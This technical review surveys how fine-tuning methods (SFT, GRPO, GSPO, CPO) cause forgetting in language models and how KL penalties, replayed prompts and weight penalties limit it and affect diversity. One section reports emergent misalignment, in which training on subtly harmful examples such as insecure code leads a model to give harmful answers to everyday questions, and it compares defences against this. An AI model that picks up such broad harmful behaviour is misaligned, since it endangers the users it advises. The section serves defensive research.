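*GFT* (2026) reports the expected pattern for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model: SFT moved it farthest from the reference model and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO kept it close and caused little. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL(π_ref‖π) and forgetting across 18 runs with their two smaller models, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

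GRPO had the smallest KL and forgot the least on every task. But between ordinary SFT and "Self-SFT", which trains on the starting model's own correct answers, the method with the larger KL forgot less in four of six cases. For instance, when Llama 3.2 1B was trained on MMLU, it lost 35 points with the method that had a KL of 39 and 29 points with the method that had a KL of 48.

Pooling the tasks also weakens the correlation. KL reached 1,255 on Countdown but never exceeded 61 on the other tasks. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 14 points after Self-SFT on MMLU with a KL of 3, but less than one point after GRPO on Countdown with a KL of 35, so no single rising curve can fit both results. Using the logarithm of KL raises the correlation across the 18 runs only to about 0.62.

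In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) studied training without a reward. They taught models new facts from either 5,000 invented news passages or 3,226 biomedical texts, then correlated the average KL per token on those documents with forgetting on two benchmarks.

| Model | Documents | Correlation with loss in instruction following | Correlation with loss in mathematics |
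|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is computed from only six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and none does. The table is therefore weak evidence against the law, although a relation as tight as the one in ParityMNIST should have shown up even with six points.

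Their results on individual skills are more informative. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news passages lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's scores by 25 points in mathematics and 15 in instruction following, but by less than 2 on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems. Because losses can differ this much between skills, a developer cannot identify the skills at risk from a single KL value. The largest losses were in skills the models had gained after pretraining. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the gain after pretraining and the loss from fine-tuning was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth.

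Two other studies found less forgetting at a larger KL, but neither tests the law directly. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning in one 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reinforcement learning model forgot less despite its larger KL from the base model. However, the study measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one, and started reinforcement learning from the SFT model. The paper suggests that preserving internal circuits matters more than KL. About 68% of the attention heads in the base model's circuit for the science task remained in use after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT.

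*CRAFT* (2026) describes a method that learns one task at a time and merges each update into a shared component. Across 11 tasks, forgetting fell as KL rose, with a rank correlation of −0.65. The method gives less weight to updates that drift farther, so the tasks with the largest KL contributed the smallest changes to the merged model.

### The role of on-policy data

GRPO differs from SFT in two main ways: it trains on the policy's own outputs, and it learns from wrong answers as well as correct ones. To separate the effects of these differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

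| Source of the outputs | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE samples outputs from the policy and makes each correct one more probable. SimPO trains on pairs of correct and incorrect outputs from a fixed dataset. At the same accuracy, the two methods that used the policy's own outputs forgot less and moved less in KL, while SimPO behaved like SFT. Learning from wrong answers therefore made little difference to forgetting.

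Chen and colleagues also ruled out GRPO's KL penalty and its comparison within groups as explanations. Without the penalty, GRPO struck a similar balance between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Plain REINFORCE, which lacks the within-group comparison, also forgot little in most cases, although it usually learned less.

Lai and colleagues also removed the penalty. Average accuracy over their seven tasks fell only from 60.0% to 59.5%, but training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. The effect was larger on a test outside those tasks, which checks whether the model reports objects that are not in a picture. Accuracy with written reasoning fell from 86.6% to 74.2% without the penalty and rose to 88.5% with it. The penalty may therefore matter more for skills outside the training sequence than their overall conclusion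 suggests.

They instead credit selective updates. GRPO skips questions whose samples all earn the same reward, whereas SFT pushes the model toward the supplied answer on every question. They present this as an empirical explanation, without a proof.

This explanation overlaps with the one from on-policy data. REINFORCE with 1–0 rewards raises the probability of every correct sample. But on a question that the policy always answers correctly, these updates cancel on average because the success rate cannot rise further. Updates on another model's answers do not cancel like this.

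Training on the starting model's own outputs is not enough to prevent forgetting. For Self-SFT, Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question from the starting model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them. These answers are samples from the filtered model, yet Self-SFT produced the 35-point loss described above.

The target cannot explain a loss that large. A tilt that raised the success rate from 50% to 99% would have a KL(π_ref‖π) of 1.6 nats, far below the 39 nats that Chen and colleagues measured. The network probably fitted the particular answers in its small dataset and made other correct answers less likely. When Chen and colleagues drew new samples at the start of each epoch, training matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy with little or no forgetting. Running SFT on the outputs collected during a GRPO run worked almost as well as GRPO.

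In ParityMNIST, SFT retained more than reinforcement learning did when Shenfeld and colleagues drew the SFT labels from an "oracle", the distribution nearest to the original network among those that are always correct. Their appendix defines the oracle by minimizing KL(π_ref‖q), which is infinite for every always-correct q if the original network gives wrong labels any probability. Their lemma instead minimizes KL(q‖π_ref), which gives the filtered model.

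The difference from Self-SFT may be due to how much of the target distribution the samples cover. With only ten possible labels, a network can learn the whole distribution from samples, but five long answers to a question give almost no information about the probabilities of all the other possible answers.

### How correct answers can damage other skills

Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show why fitting a target by reverse KL need not cause more forgetting than fitting it by forward KL, which SFT minimizes. One might expect more forgetting because reverse KL is mode-seeking, meaning that the policy can settle on one mode (a separate cluster of outputs that a distribution favours) and ignore the rest, whereas forward KL is mode-covering.

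In one experiment, outputs were points on a line, and the target had one bump of probability for old knowledge and another for the new task. A policy that was a single bump over the old knowledge had to leave that position to reach the new one, and reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL. By the time the policy covered 90% of the new bump, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.70 under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL.

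The order changed when the policy started with two bumps, one near the old knowledge and one partway to the new task. Reverse KL trained on the policy's own samples. Samples from the first bump already fit the target, so they changed the policy little, while samples from the second moved that bump toward the new task. Forward KL trained only on new-task data, so it also shifted weight from the first bump to the second. The overlap with the old knowledge fell by 0.12 under forward KL and barely changed under reverse KL. When the new task was farther away, reverse KL started to cause forgetting too.

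*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a sharper version. If the data come only from the new task, the best forward-KL fit gives the old bump no weight. Reverse KL toward a target that contains both bumps hardly disturbs the old one. The direction of the divergence is only part of the explanation, because only the reverse-KL target includes the old behaviour. Mixing old examples into the SFT data gives the old bump a weight equal to their share of the data.

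Both models put old and new behaviour into one distribution, whereas a language model has a separate distribution for every prompt. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to a language model, a classifier that shares its weights across prompts. Each prompt has one correct meaning, which the classifier can express in several ways. The teacher always gives the correct meaning but uses some expressions more often than others.

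Suppose a teacher always writes "Yes" when the answer is yes, but alternates between "No" and "Incorrect" when it is no. SFT teaches the classifier to score "Yes" highly on prompts that resemble the new task's typical prompt, partly because of features unrelated to the correct answer. On a close question whose answer is no, "Yes" can then outscore both alternatives. Liang and colleagues prove that, for at least a limited period of training, SFT causes errors on an earlier task in this way even though every example is correct. Reinforcement learning with exact gradients causes no such errors if the classifier starts with perfect accuracy and no preference among expressions.

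In this simple model, the harmful change is moving probability among equally correct outputs, which an exact projection never does. This increases KL without increasing the reward, so forgetting comes from the part of the KL that the reward did not require.

A comparison of larger models fits this account. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from Qwen3-32B to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT. SFT caused much broader forgetting in Gemma, whose own answers presumably resembled the teacher's less. The Qwen model trained by SFT beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training data. However, Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, so it also had more of the skills that Padmanabhan and colleagues found most fragile.

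### Gentler supervised training

Much of the gap between the methods may come from training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated several of these experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches for SFT. When Qwen 2.5 7B was trained to use tools, these settings lowered its score on the new task by 1.03 points and raised its score on old abilities by 9.27 points. The paper also revisited the experiment that trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, which produced the 38.5-point loss in the first table. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's accuracy with essentially no loss.

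Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate for Self-SFT, but it didn't reach the same accuracy even with more epochs. Batch size may account for the disagreement. Smaller batches give the model more updates per epoch, so it can learn the task in many small steps. Shenfeld and colleagues tried small batches for their language models but no SFT learning rate below 0.00001, so they may also have missed gentler settings.

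Joshi and colleagues found that a form of self-distillation, an on-policy method that trains on the model's own attempts, can also cause severe forgetting. It tolerated a wider range of settings than SFT, but with aggressive settings the model still forgot a lot for a small gain in accuracy. On-policy data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for retention.

These results are weaker evidence against the KL law. A lower learning rate would normally keep the policy closer to the reference model, and that may be why SFT with a low learning rate forgets little, as the law predicts.

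### Cause or marker?

The oracle labels are the best evidence that KL plays a causal role, because changing the target to a nearer one reduced forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also examined individual training steps in ParityMNIST and found that steps that changed KL more tended to point in the direction that increased the error on clothing. But besides reducing KL, oracle labels remove the need for the network to learn an arbitrary preference among correct answers. In the model of Liang and colleagues, learning such a preference is enough to cause forgetting.

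Penalizing KL directly has had mixed results. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty to fine-tuning on the news passages. In Qwen 2.5 3B, mathematics accuracy fell from 37% to 36% with the penalty and to 24% without it, but the penalty also lowered the model's score on questions about the passages from 45% to 37%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics accuracy fell from 50% to 28% with the penalty and to 24% without it. If KL on the training data were the main cause of forgetting, penalizing it should have helped more consistently.

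The GRPO experiments without a KL penalty don't establish whether distance predicts forgetting either. On-policy training tends to keep the model close to the reference model even without the penalty, so removing it may hardly have changed the distance.

KL on the new task is better understood as a marker of forgetting than as its cause. The weight update that changes a model's answers to chemistry questions can also change its answers about clothing or code. How closely the two changes correspond depends on the tasks and the network. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the related point that penalties protect old tasks only if the new prompts are similar enough to the old ones.

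Measurements of the models' internal representations support this reading. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how trained models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the fine-tuning task. On a scale where 1 means that training left the pattern of similarities between paragraphs unchanged, the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar new-task accuracy scored 0.56. They acknowledge that they have no mechanism linking a larger KL on the new task to the loss of old skills, and that they have not tested the relation in the largest models.

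*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that forgetting also depends on the model's capacity, the size of the dataset and the learning rates in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy is a noisy measure of forgetting because, as Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, a change in accuracy on an old task combines what the model lost with any improvement from the new training.

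KL is still useful for comparing runs of one model on one task, since it requires no data from old tasks. A developer who knows which abilities to keep can also test them directly. Joshi and colleagues found that testing a small subset of old abilities let them choose settings almost as good as those chosen with the full set of tests.

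## Why can a penalty on training prompts fail to protect other abilities?

The penalty can fail because a change in the weights that costs little on the training prompts may do great damage on others.

### Two prompts, one network

Suppose a toy model has two adjustable weights, a and b, and only two prompts, a mathematics question and a French sentence to translate. The log odds of a correct answer are a for the mathematics question and b − a for the French sentence. At the start, a is 0 and b is log 9, so the model is right 50% of the time on the mathematics question and 90% of the time on the French sentence.

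Fine-tuning then rewards correct answers to the mathematics question, with λ = log 9. The tilted distribution gives the correct answer 90% of the time, and the policy matches it exactly when a = log 9, whatever the value of b. French accuracy stays at 90% if b doubles to 2 log 9, but approaches zero as b decreases without limit. The KL divergence on the mathematics question is 0.37 nats in every case.

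Neither the reward nor the penalty depends on b, so gradient training leaves b at log 9. Raising a to log 9 therefore lowers French accuracy from 90% to 50%. Doubling β halves λ, and French and mathematics accuracy both end at 75%. In this model, a stronger penalty protects French only by limiting mathematics accuracy. With a penalty on the French sentence, training would raise b along with a, so the model could reach 90% on both.

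The connection can also help. If the log odds for French were b + a, learning mathematics would improve the translation.

### A bound that uses the old prompts

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* proves a limit on forgetting in terms of KL on the old task:

loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B √(H/2 × mean token KL)

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and H is the maximum output length in tokens. The token KL is KL(π_old‖π), where π_old is the policy before the new training. It is averaged over old-task prompts and π_old's responses to them.

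The proof rescales the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and applies Pinsker's inequality to it. The formula then follows because the KL divergence between whole outputs is H times the mean token KL.

For example, if the reward is 0 or 1, then B = 1. With H = 200 and a mean token KL of 0.0001 nats, the bound is √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1, so accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. At 0.01 nats per token, the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the drop in accuracy. For outputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the limit in the paper's training runs, guaranteeing a drop of at most 10 points would require a mean token KL of about 0.00001 nats.

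The bound can be nearly tight. In the toy model, KL(π_old‖π) on the French sentence is 0.37 nats, which limits the loss of accuracy to 0.43, and the actual loss is 0.40. The bound can also be loose, because rewording old answers can make the KL large without making the policy less accurate.

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), has its arguments in the opposite order from the bound. This matters little, because Pinsker's inequality holds for either order. The choice of prompts matters more, because the bound requires a small KL divergence on the old prompts, while the penalty is computed on the training prompts.

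### Forgetting on newer tasks

Lai and colleagues found little forgetting with reinforcement learning, but their datasets were two to seven years older than their model, so the model may have seen similar material in pretraining. *RL Forgets!* therefore introduces a benchmark of five datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medical images, route-finding, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts.

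The researchers trained Qwen3-VL vision-language models on the five tasks in sequence. The table gives average accuracy over the tasks, measured right after training on each one and again at the end of the sequence. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, limits changes in the probability of whole outputs instead of single tokens. Here it had no KL penalty.

| Model and method | Just after each task | At the end | Drop, points |
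|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SFT | 57.5% | 35.3% | 22.2 |
| 2B, GRPO without KL | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 |
| 2B, GRPO with KL | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 |
| 2B, GSPO | 64.7% | 49.9% | 14.8 |
| 4B, SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| 4B, GRPO without KL | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| 4B, GRPO with KL | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| 4B, GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained with SFT, but they still forgot a lot. The comparison is uneven because the SFT models learned to give answers directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning. Abilities outside the five tasks also declined. The 4B model's average across eleven scores on general image-understanding tests fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 50.9% with GSPO.

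The paper concludes that GRPO's KL term fails to reduce forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn. Its figures support the second claim better than the first. The penalty gave some protection, as the drop was smaller with it at both model sizes, but its effect on learning varied widely. The 4B model learned almost as much with the penalty as without it and finished 3.7 points higher. The 2B model learned 7.1 points less with the penalty and finished 2.0 points lower, so its drop may have been smaller partly because it had learned less to begin with.

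### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues compared strengthening the KL penalty with adding a term for pretraining text to InstructGPT's objective. Up to a constant, this term is a penalty on the forward KL from the pretraining data to the policy.

The table shows its effect on the 175-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples in each test prompt. The scales differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

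| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After PPO | After PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

In a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β instead did not fully restore SQuAD and DROP scores, even at β = 2, a hundred times the default, and the reward fell sharply. The test used the original GPT-3 model as the reference for the penalty, so a damaged reference model cannot explain the failure. The pretraining term restored both scores with little loss of reward.

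At the ratio they chose, the extra text doubled the training time. The protection also weakened with longer training. When they trained the small model for twice as long, both scores fell slightly below GPT-3's.

The later *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) found that, with one particular reward model, a KL penalty with β = 0.04 was enough by itself to protect common sense and reading comprehension, but not programming or mathematics. The developers also mixed in pretraining text. Giving it too much weight interfered with learning from the reward, while giving it too little barely reduced the losses in ability.

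### KL terms on other prompts

A developer who has prompts for an old skill can apply the KL penalty to them directly. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with Qwen3 models trained first on mathematics and then on general chat. During the chat stage, the penalty applied only to the earlier mathematics prompts.

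The paper also proposes a narrower penalty, CoKL, which compares the two models only on correct answers. It penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of those answers but not in the success rate, so the policy can learn to make fewer mistakes without penalty.

In the table, a mathematics score of 100 means the model kept the ability it had before the chat stage, and 0 means it lost as much as a model trained without a penalty. A chat score of 100 means it learned as much about chat as a model trained without a penalty.

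| Penalty on mathematics prompts | Mathematics, 0.6B | Mathematics, 1.7B | Mathematics, 4B | Chat, 0.6B | Chat, 1.7B | Chat, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 68 | 26 | −340 | 85 | 102 | 78 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 71 | 73 | 45 | 93 | 98 | 102 |
| CoKL | 72 | 75 | 46 | 101 | 101 | 104 |

Penalizing KL(π_ref‖π) on the old prompts preserved between 45% and 73% of the ability the model would otherwise have lost, with little harm to chat. The usual direction, KL(π‖π_ref), was much less reliable. Its score of −340 probably overstates the damage, because the scale divides by the ability lost without a penalty, which may have been small. Still, the model trained with this penalty did worse at mathematics than the one trained with no penalty.

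Both directions of the KL divergence are zero only when the policy matches the reference model, so the difference must come from training. This is possibly because a sampled estimate of KL(π_ref‖π) uses the reference model's answers and increases when the policy becomes unlikely to give them, while an estimate of KL(π‖π_ref) uses the policy's own answers and so leaves out the ones it has stopped giving.

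Most of CoKL's benefit seems to come from the reference model's answers. Simply training on the correct ones gave mathematics scores of 74, 73 and 43. *Forgetting in Language Models* found a similarly small difference. Before each new task, the researchers froze a copy of the model and sampled examples of earlier tasks from it. A KL(π_ref‖π) penalty on these examples gave the least forgetting, but ordinary next-token training on them did almost as well. Neither method required stored data.

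The extra prompts can come from a different skill than the one being tested. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) trained a student model to match a mathematics specialist's token probabilities on answers that the student wrote. It then added programming prompts on which the student had to match the original model. Five of eight scores on other tests improved, including a rise from 60.8% to 67.5% on the 2025 AIME, while accuracy on the training task fell by only 0.18 points. The other three scores did not improve, so the programming prompts did not protect every ability.

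Old prompts can also help without a KL term. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) kept rewarding the model on earlier tasks while it learned new ones. This raised average final accuracy by 6.4 points compared with training on each task in turn. The gain depended on the current policy generating new answers to the old prompts, which is consistent with the earlier evidence for on-policy data.

### When a penalty on the training prompts works

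Sometimes a change on the training prompts spreads so strongly through shared weights that a penalty on those prompts is enough to contain it. This can happen in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm when asked an everyday question.

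Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers in four fields. They compared two defences, applying a KL penalty on the same training examples and mixing in 5% ordinary chat data. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to general questions and to questions from the training field. A high percentage in the training field means the defence did not stop the model from learning the behaviour it was trained on.

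| Training field | General: no defence | General: KL | General: chat data | In field: no defence | In field: KL | In field: chat data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 51.7 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.0 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 17.2 |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by more than 90% in every field without using any general prompts. This is strong evidence that such a penalty can sometimes protect behaviour outside the training prompts, probably because the same internal features control harmful answers in many fields. If so, limiting how much the model changes on the training prompts would also limit how much it changes elsewhere. Kaczér and colleagues cite studies that found such features, and another study showing that a model needs a smaller weight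 change to become misaligned in general than in one field alone.

However, the penalty also blocked between 31% and 62% of the narrow learning, while the chat data blocked almost none. The penalty interfered most with learning an artificial algebra task that swapped the meanings of the operators. Models trained without a penalty solved 30% to 38% of these problems, but those trained with it solved at most 1%. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language the model could barely use, where accuracy was 45% with it and 42% without.

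Chat data had a different side effect. In the security experiment, it raised the share of incoherent answers to general questions from 19% to 26%. Kaczér and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing examples to which a misaligned model assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and by leaving out refusals. With these examples, 15% of the answers were incoherent and 1.3% were harmful.

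### Protecting weights instead of prompts

Sometimes a developer no longer has the old prompts, or may not keep them for privacy reasons. *RL Forgets!* proposes replacing the KL divergence on old prompts with a penalty on changes to the weights. KL(π_old‖π) is zero when the weights have not changed, and its slope there is also zero, so for small changes it is approximately quadratic:

KL on old prompts ≈ ½ Σ F_jk Δ_j Δ_k

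Δ_j is the change in weight j. F_jk, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, is the average product of the slopes of log π with respect to weights j and k, measured on the old policy's outputs. When F_jj is large, a small change in weight j alters the old behaviour a lot.

For the French sentence in the toy model, the approximation is 0.045 (Δ_a − Δ_b)². When a rises by log 9, it gives 0.22 nats, but the true value is 0.37, because the change is too large for a quadratic to be accurate. The formula correctly gives zero when a and b rise by the same amount.

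A large network has too many pairs of weights to store the whole matrix, so researchers usually keep only the diagonal entries, F_jj. In the toy model, this leaves a penalty of 0.045 (Δ_a² + Δ_b²), which also penalizes the harmless joint change. Diagonal methods can therefore discourage the solution that keeps both skills.

Computing even the diagonal requires old prompts and extra gradient calculations. The paper's method, continual policy optimization (CPO), avoids this by using how far each weight moved while the model learned the old task. After each task, CPO marks the 2.5% of weights that moved most in each part of the network, or 10% for the 2B model. It then penalizes the absolute size of any later change to those weights.

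The paper proves that under plain stochastic gradient descent, a weight's expected squared movement equals its Fisher entry multiplied by a factor that depends on the weight. Ranking weights by movement therefore comes closest to ranking them by Fisher entry when this factor varies little between weights. The experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so the proof does not directly apply to them.

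CPO nevertheless worked well on the two larger models. The 4B model's average accuracy fell only 2.4 points, from 69.7% just after each task to 67.3% at the end. With GSPO, the algorithm CPO builds on, it fell 14.1 points. The 8B model's accuracy fell 1.7 points with CPO. In both models, KL on earlier tasks stayed well below its level under GSPO. The 2B model still lost 11.5 points, almost as much as with GRPO without a KL penalty, although CPO gave it the highest final accuracy of any method. More than half of the 4B model's final advantage over GSPO came from route-finding, where it scored 74% with CPO and 43% with GSPO.

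Tests of CPO's parts support the choice of weights more than they support the Fisher derivation. Protecting the same number of random weights gave the 4B model a final accuracy of 56.2%, about the same as GSPO's 55.9%. A squared penalty on the weights that moved most, which is closer to the quadratic formula, reached only 57.4%. The paper suggests that a squared penalty allows many small changes that add up, while an absolute penalty keeps most of the protected weights almost fixed.

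*RECALL* (2026) trained robot-control models on new tasks while replaying earlier data. The success rate on other tasks was 83.6% when the researchers replayed only data relevant to the new tasks, compared with 90.0% when they replayed a broader set. Adding elastic weight consolidation, an older method based on diagonal Fisher information, did not reliably make up for the missing data.

### Do trained models keep the same circuits?

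If shared weights cause forgetting, the effects may be visible in a model's internal mechanisms even when they don't appear in its output probabilities. In the study mentioned earlier, Rojas Nunez and colleagues looked for circuits of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then with a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty.

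To find a circuit, researchers ran a model on a chemistry question and replaced the activity of some attention heads with activity from an altered version of the question, such as one with the answer options swapped. They then searched for a small set of heads for which this replacement changed the answer as expected. The circuit had 297 heads in the original model, about 265 after supervised fine-tuning and 296 after reinforcement learning.

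These circuits are so large that much of their overlap with the original circuit would occur by chance. The SFT circuit includes 52% of the original heads, and a random set of the same size would include 46%. For the circuit after reinforcement learning, the figures are 68% and 51%. The overlap beyond chance is therefore about 6 points for SFT and 17 for reinforcement learning. Repeating the search on an unchanged model would show how much of the remaining difference is noise.

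The design also makes the result hard to interpret. Because reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, the study compares SFT alone with SFT followed by more training, and the later stage may have brought some original heads back into use. The researchers searched for circuits on the new task, so their result suggests that the final model answers science questions with more of the original heads, but it does not show that the circuits for older skills survived. They tested one model and one training task, and did not examine the network's other layers, which may store much of its knowledge.

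The model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less despite its larger KL divergence on the old tasks. This is compatible with the bound in *RL Forgets!*, which only limits how large forgetting can be.

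## Is the loss of diversity already in the target?

The loss is partly in the target. When acceptable outputs earn different rewards and the penalty is weak, the tilted distribution puts nearly all its probability on the few that score highest, so even a perfect training algorithm would produce a narrow model. When acceptable outputs earn equal rewards, as they do from a checker that marks answers right or wrong, the tilted distribution is as varied among correct answers as the reference model was. Any loss of variety among them must come from training.

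### The log-odds formula

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what a model would look like if training solved the KL-regularized problem perfectly. They compare two outputs at a time. Taking logarithms of the earlier formula for the odds between two outputs, with λ = 1/β, gives

log [p_λ(y) / p_λ(y′)] = log [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] + [r(y) − r(y′)] / β

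The log-odds in the target are the reference log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β.

Suppose the reference model gives two poems the same probability, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. With β = 0.001, which is common in practice, this gap adds 100 to the log-odds, so the higher-scoring poem is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, times as likely under the target. With β = 0.1, it would be only 2.7 times as likely.

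Outputs with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. If that model produces one correct proof 15 times as often as another with the same reward, weakening the penalty doesn't change the ratio.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which output is more probable in the target. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common output has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log probability of −4.05, and a rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The two are equally probable in the target when β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. The common output is more probable when β is above that value, and the higher-reward output is more probable when β is below it. At β = 0.01, the higher-reward output is about ten billion times as probable as the common one.

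GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the usual objective has a narrow target by construction, whether rewards are equal or unequal. This is right when rewards are unequal and β is small. When rewards are equal, the conclusion depends on their definition of a diverse target, which requires every high-reward output to have a high probability. A target that copies a lopsided reference model doesn't meet this definition, even though it keeps all the variety the reference model had among correct answers.

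### Why nonzero probabilities do not prevent collapse

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. They train one model to insert errors into math solutions and another to detect them, with a KL penalty on both. They prove that the ideal policy gives every possible output a positive probability if the reference model does, and infer that the ideal policy cannot suffer mode collapse.

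The proof is correct, but it doesn't support the inference. The lower-scoring poem in the two-poem example has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A computer drawing a billion samples every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have produced it. Models that have plainly collapsed would also pass the same test, because a standard language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability with or without a KL penalty.

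A small KL divergence does not guarantee diversity either. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) points out that a policy can stay close to the reference model while concentrating on a narrow set of high-reward responses. As with the filtered model, keeping only a set of outputs with reference probability s gives a KL divergence of log(1/s). Ziegler and colleagues allowed their sentiment model 10 nats, which is enough to restrict it to a set that the reference model reaches about once in 22,000 samples.

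Developers still rely on the KL penalty to preserve diversity. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which trains image generators, credits the penalty with reducing mode collapse by limiting the loss of entropy. It uses β = 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them. At β = 0.01, a reward gap of only 0.1 between two images multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward image by about 22,000.

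### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

The rule of thumb that reverse KL is mode-seeking and forward KL is mode-covering applies when a policy is fitted to a fixed target it cannot match. When GX-Chen and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a target with two bumps, the curve settled on one bump under reverse KL and spread across both under forward KL. When they used a distribution flexible enough to match the target, both directions recovered both bumps. The rule is therefore not enough reason to expect that penalizing KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref) will preserve diversity.

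The KL penalty measures distance from the reference model, not from the target, so reversing its direction changes the target. The optimal policy under KL(π‖π_ref) is the tilted distribution, while under KL(π_ref‖π) it gives each output y probability β π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)), the formula given earlier for k3 in the loss. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, maximizing reward with the KL(π_ref‖π) penalty isn't equivalent to a forward-KL fit to any fixed target. Fine-tuning a model on its own high-reward outputs comes closer to a forward-KL fit.

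For two outputs that are equally probable under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the two penalties leave the lower-scoring output with these probabilities:

| β | Penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) | Penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.048 |
| 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.005 |

The target for KL(π_ref‖π) also narrows as β falls, but much more slowly. A developer could get the same 0.048 shown in the middle row from the usual penalty by setting β to 0.033.

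*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) offers evidence for the rule of thumb. Its models produced a single style of solution when trained with the usual penalty and several styles when trained with a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π). The chance of solving a problem within a fixed number of attempts fell both with the usual penalty and with no penalty. However, if a checker gives every correct answer the same reward, both targets keep the reference model's odds among correct answers, so the targets can't explain the difference. The cause may be, as suggested earlier for penalties on old prompts, that an estimate of KL(π_ref‖π) uses the reference model's own answers.

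### How preference data sharpen the target

A reward model trained on human comparisons rarely gives two good answers the same score. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that the reward difference between two answers equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. Substituting this into the log-odds formula gives

odds in the target = reference odds × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

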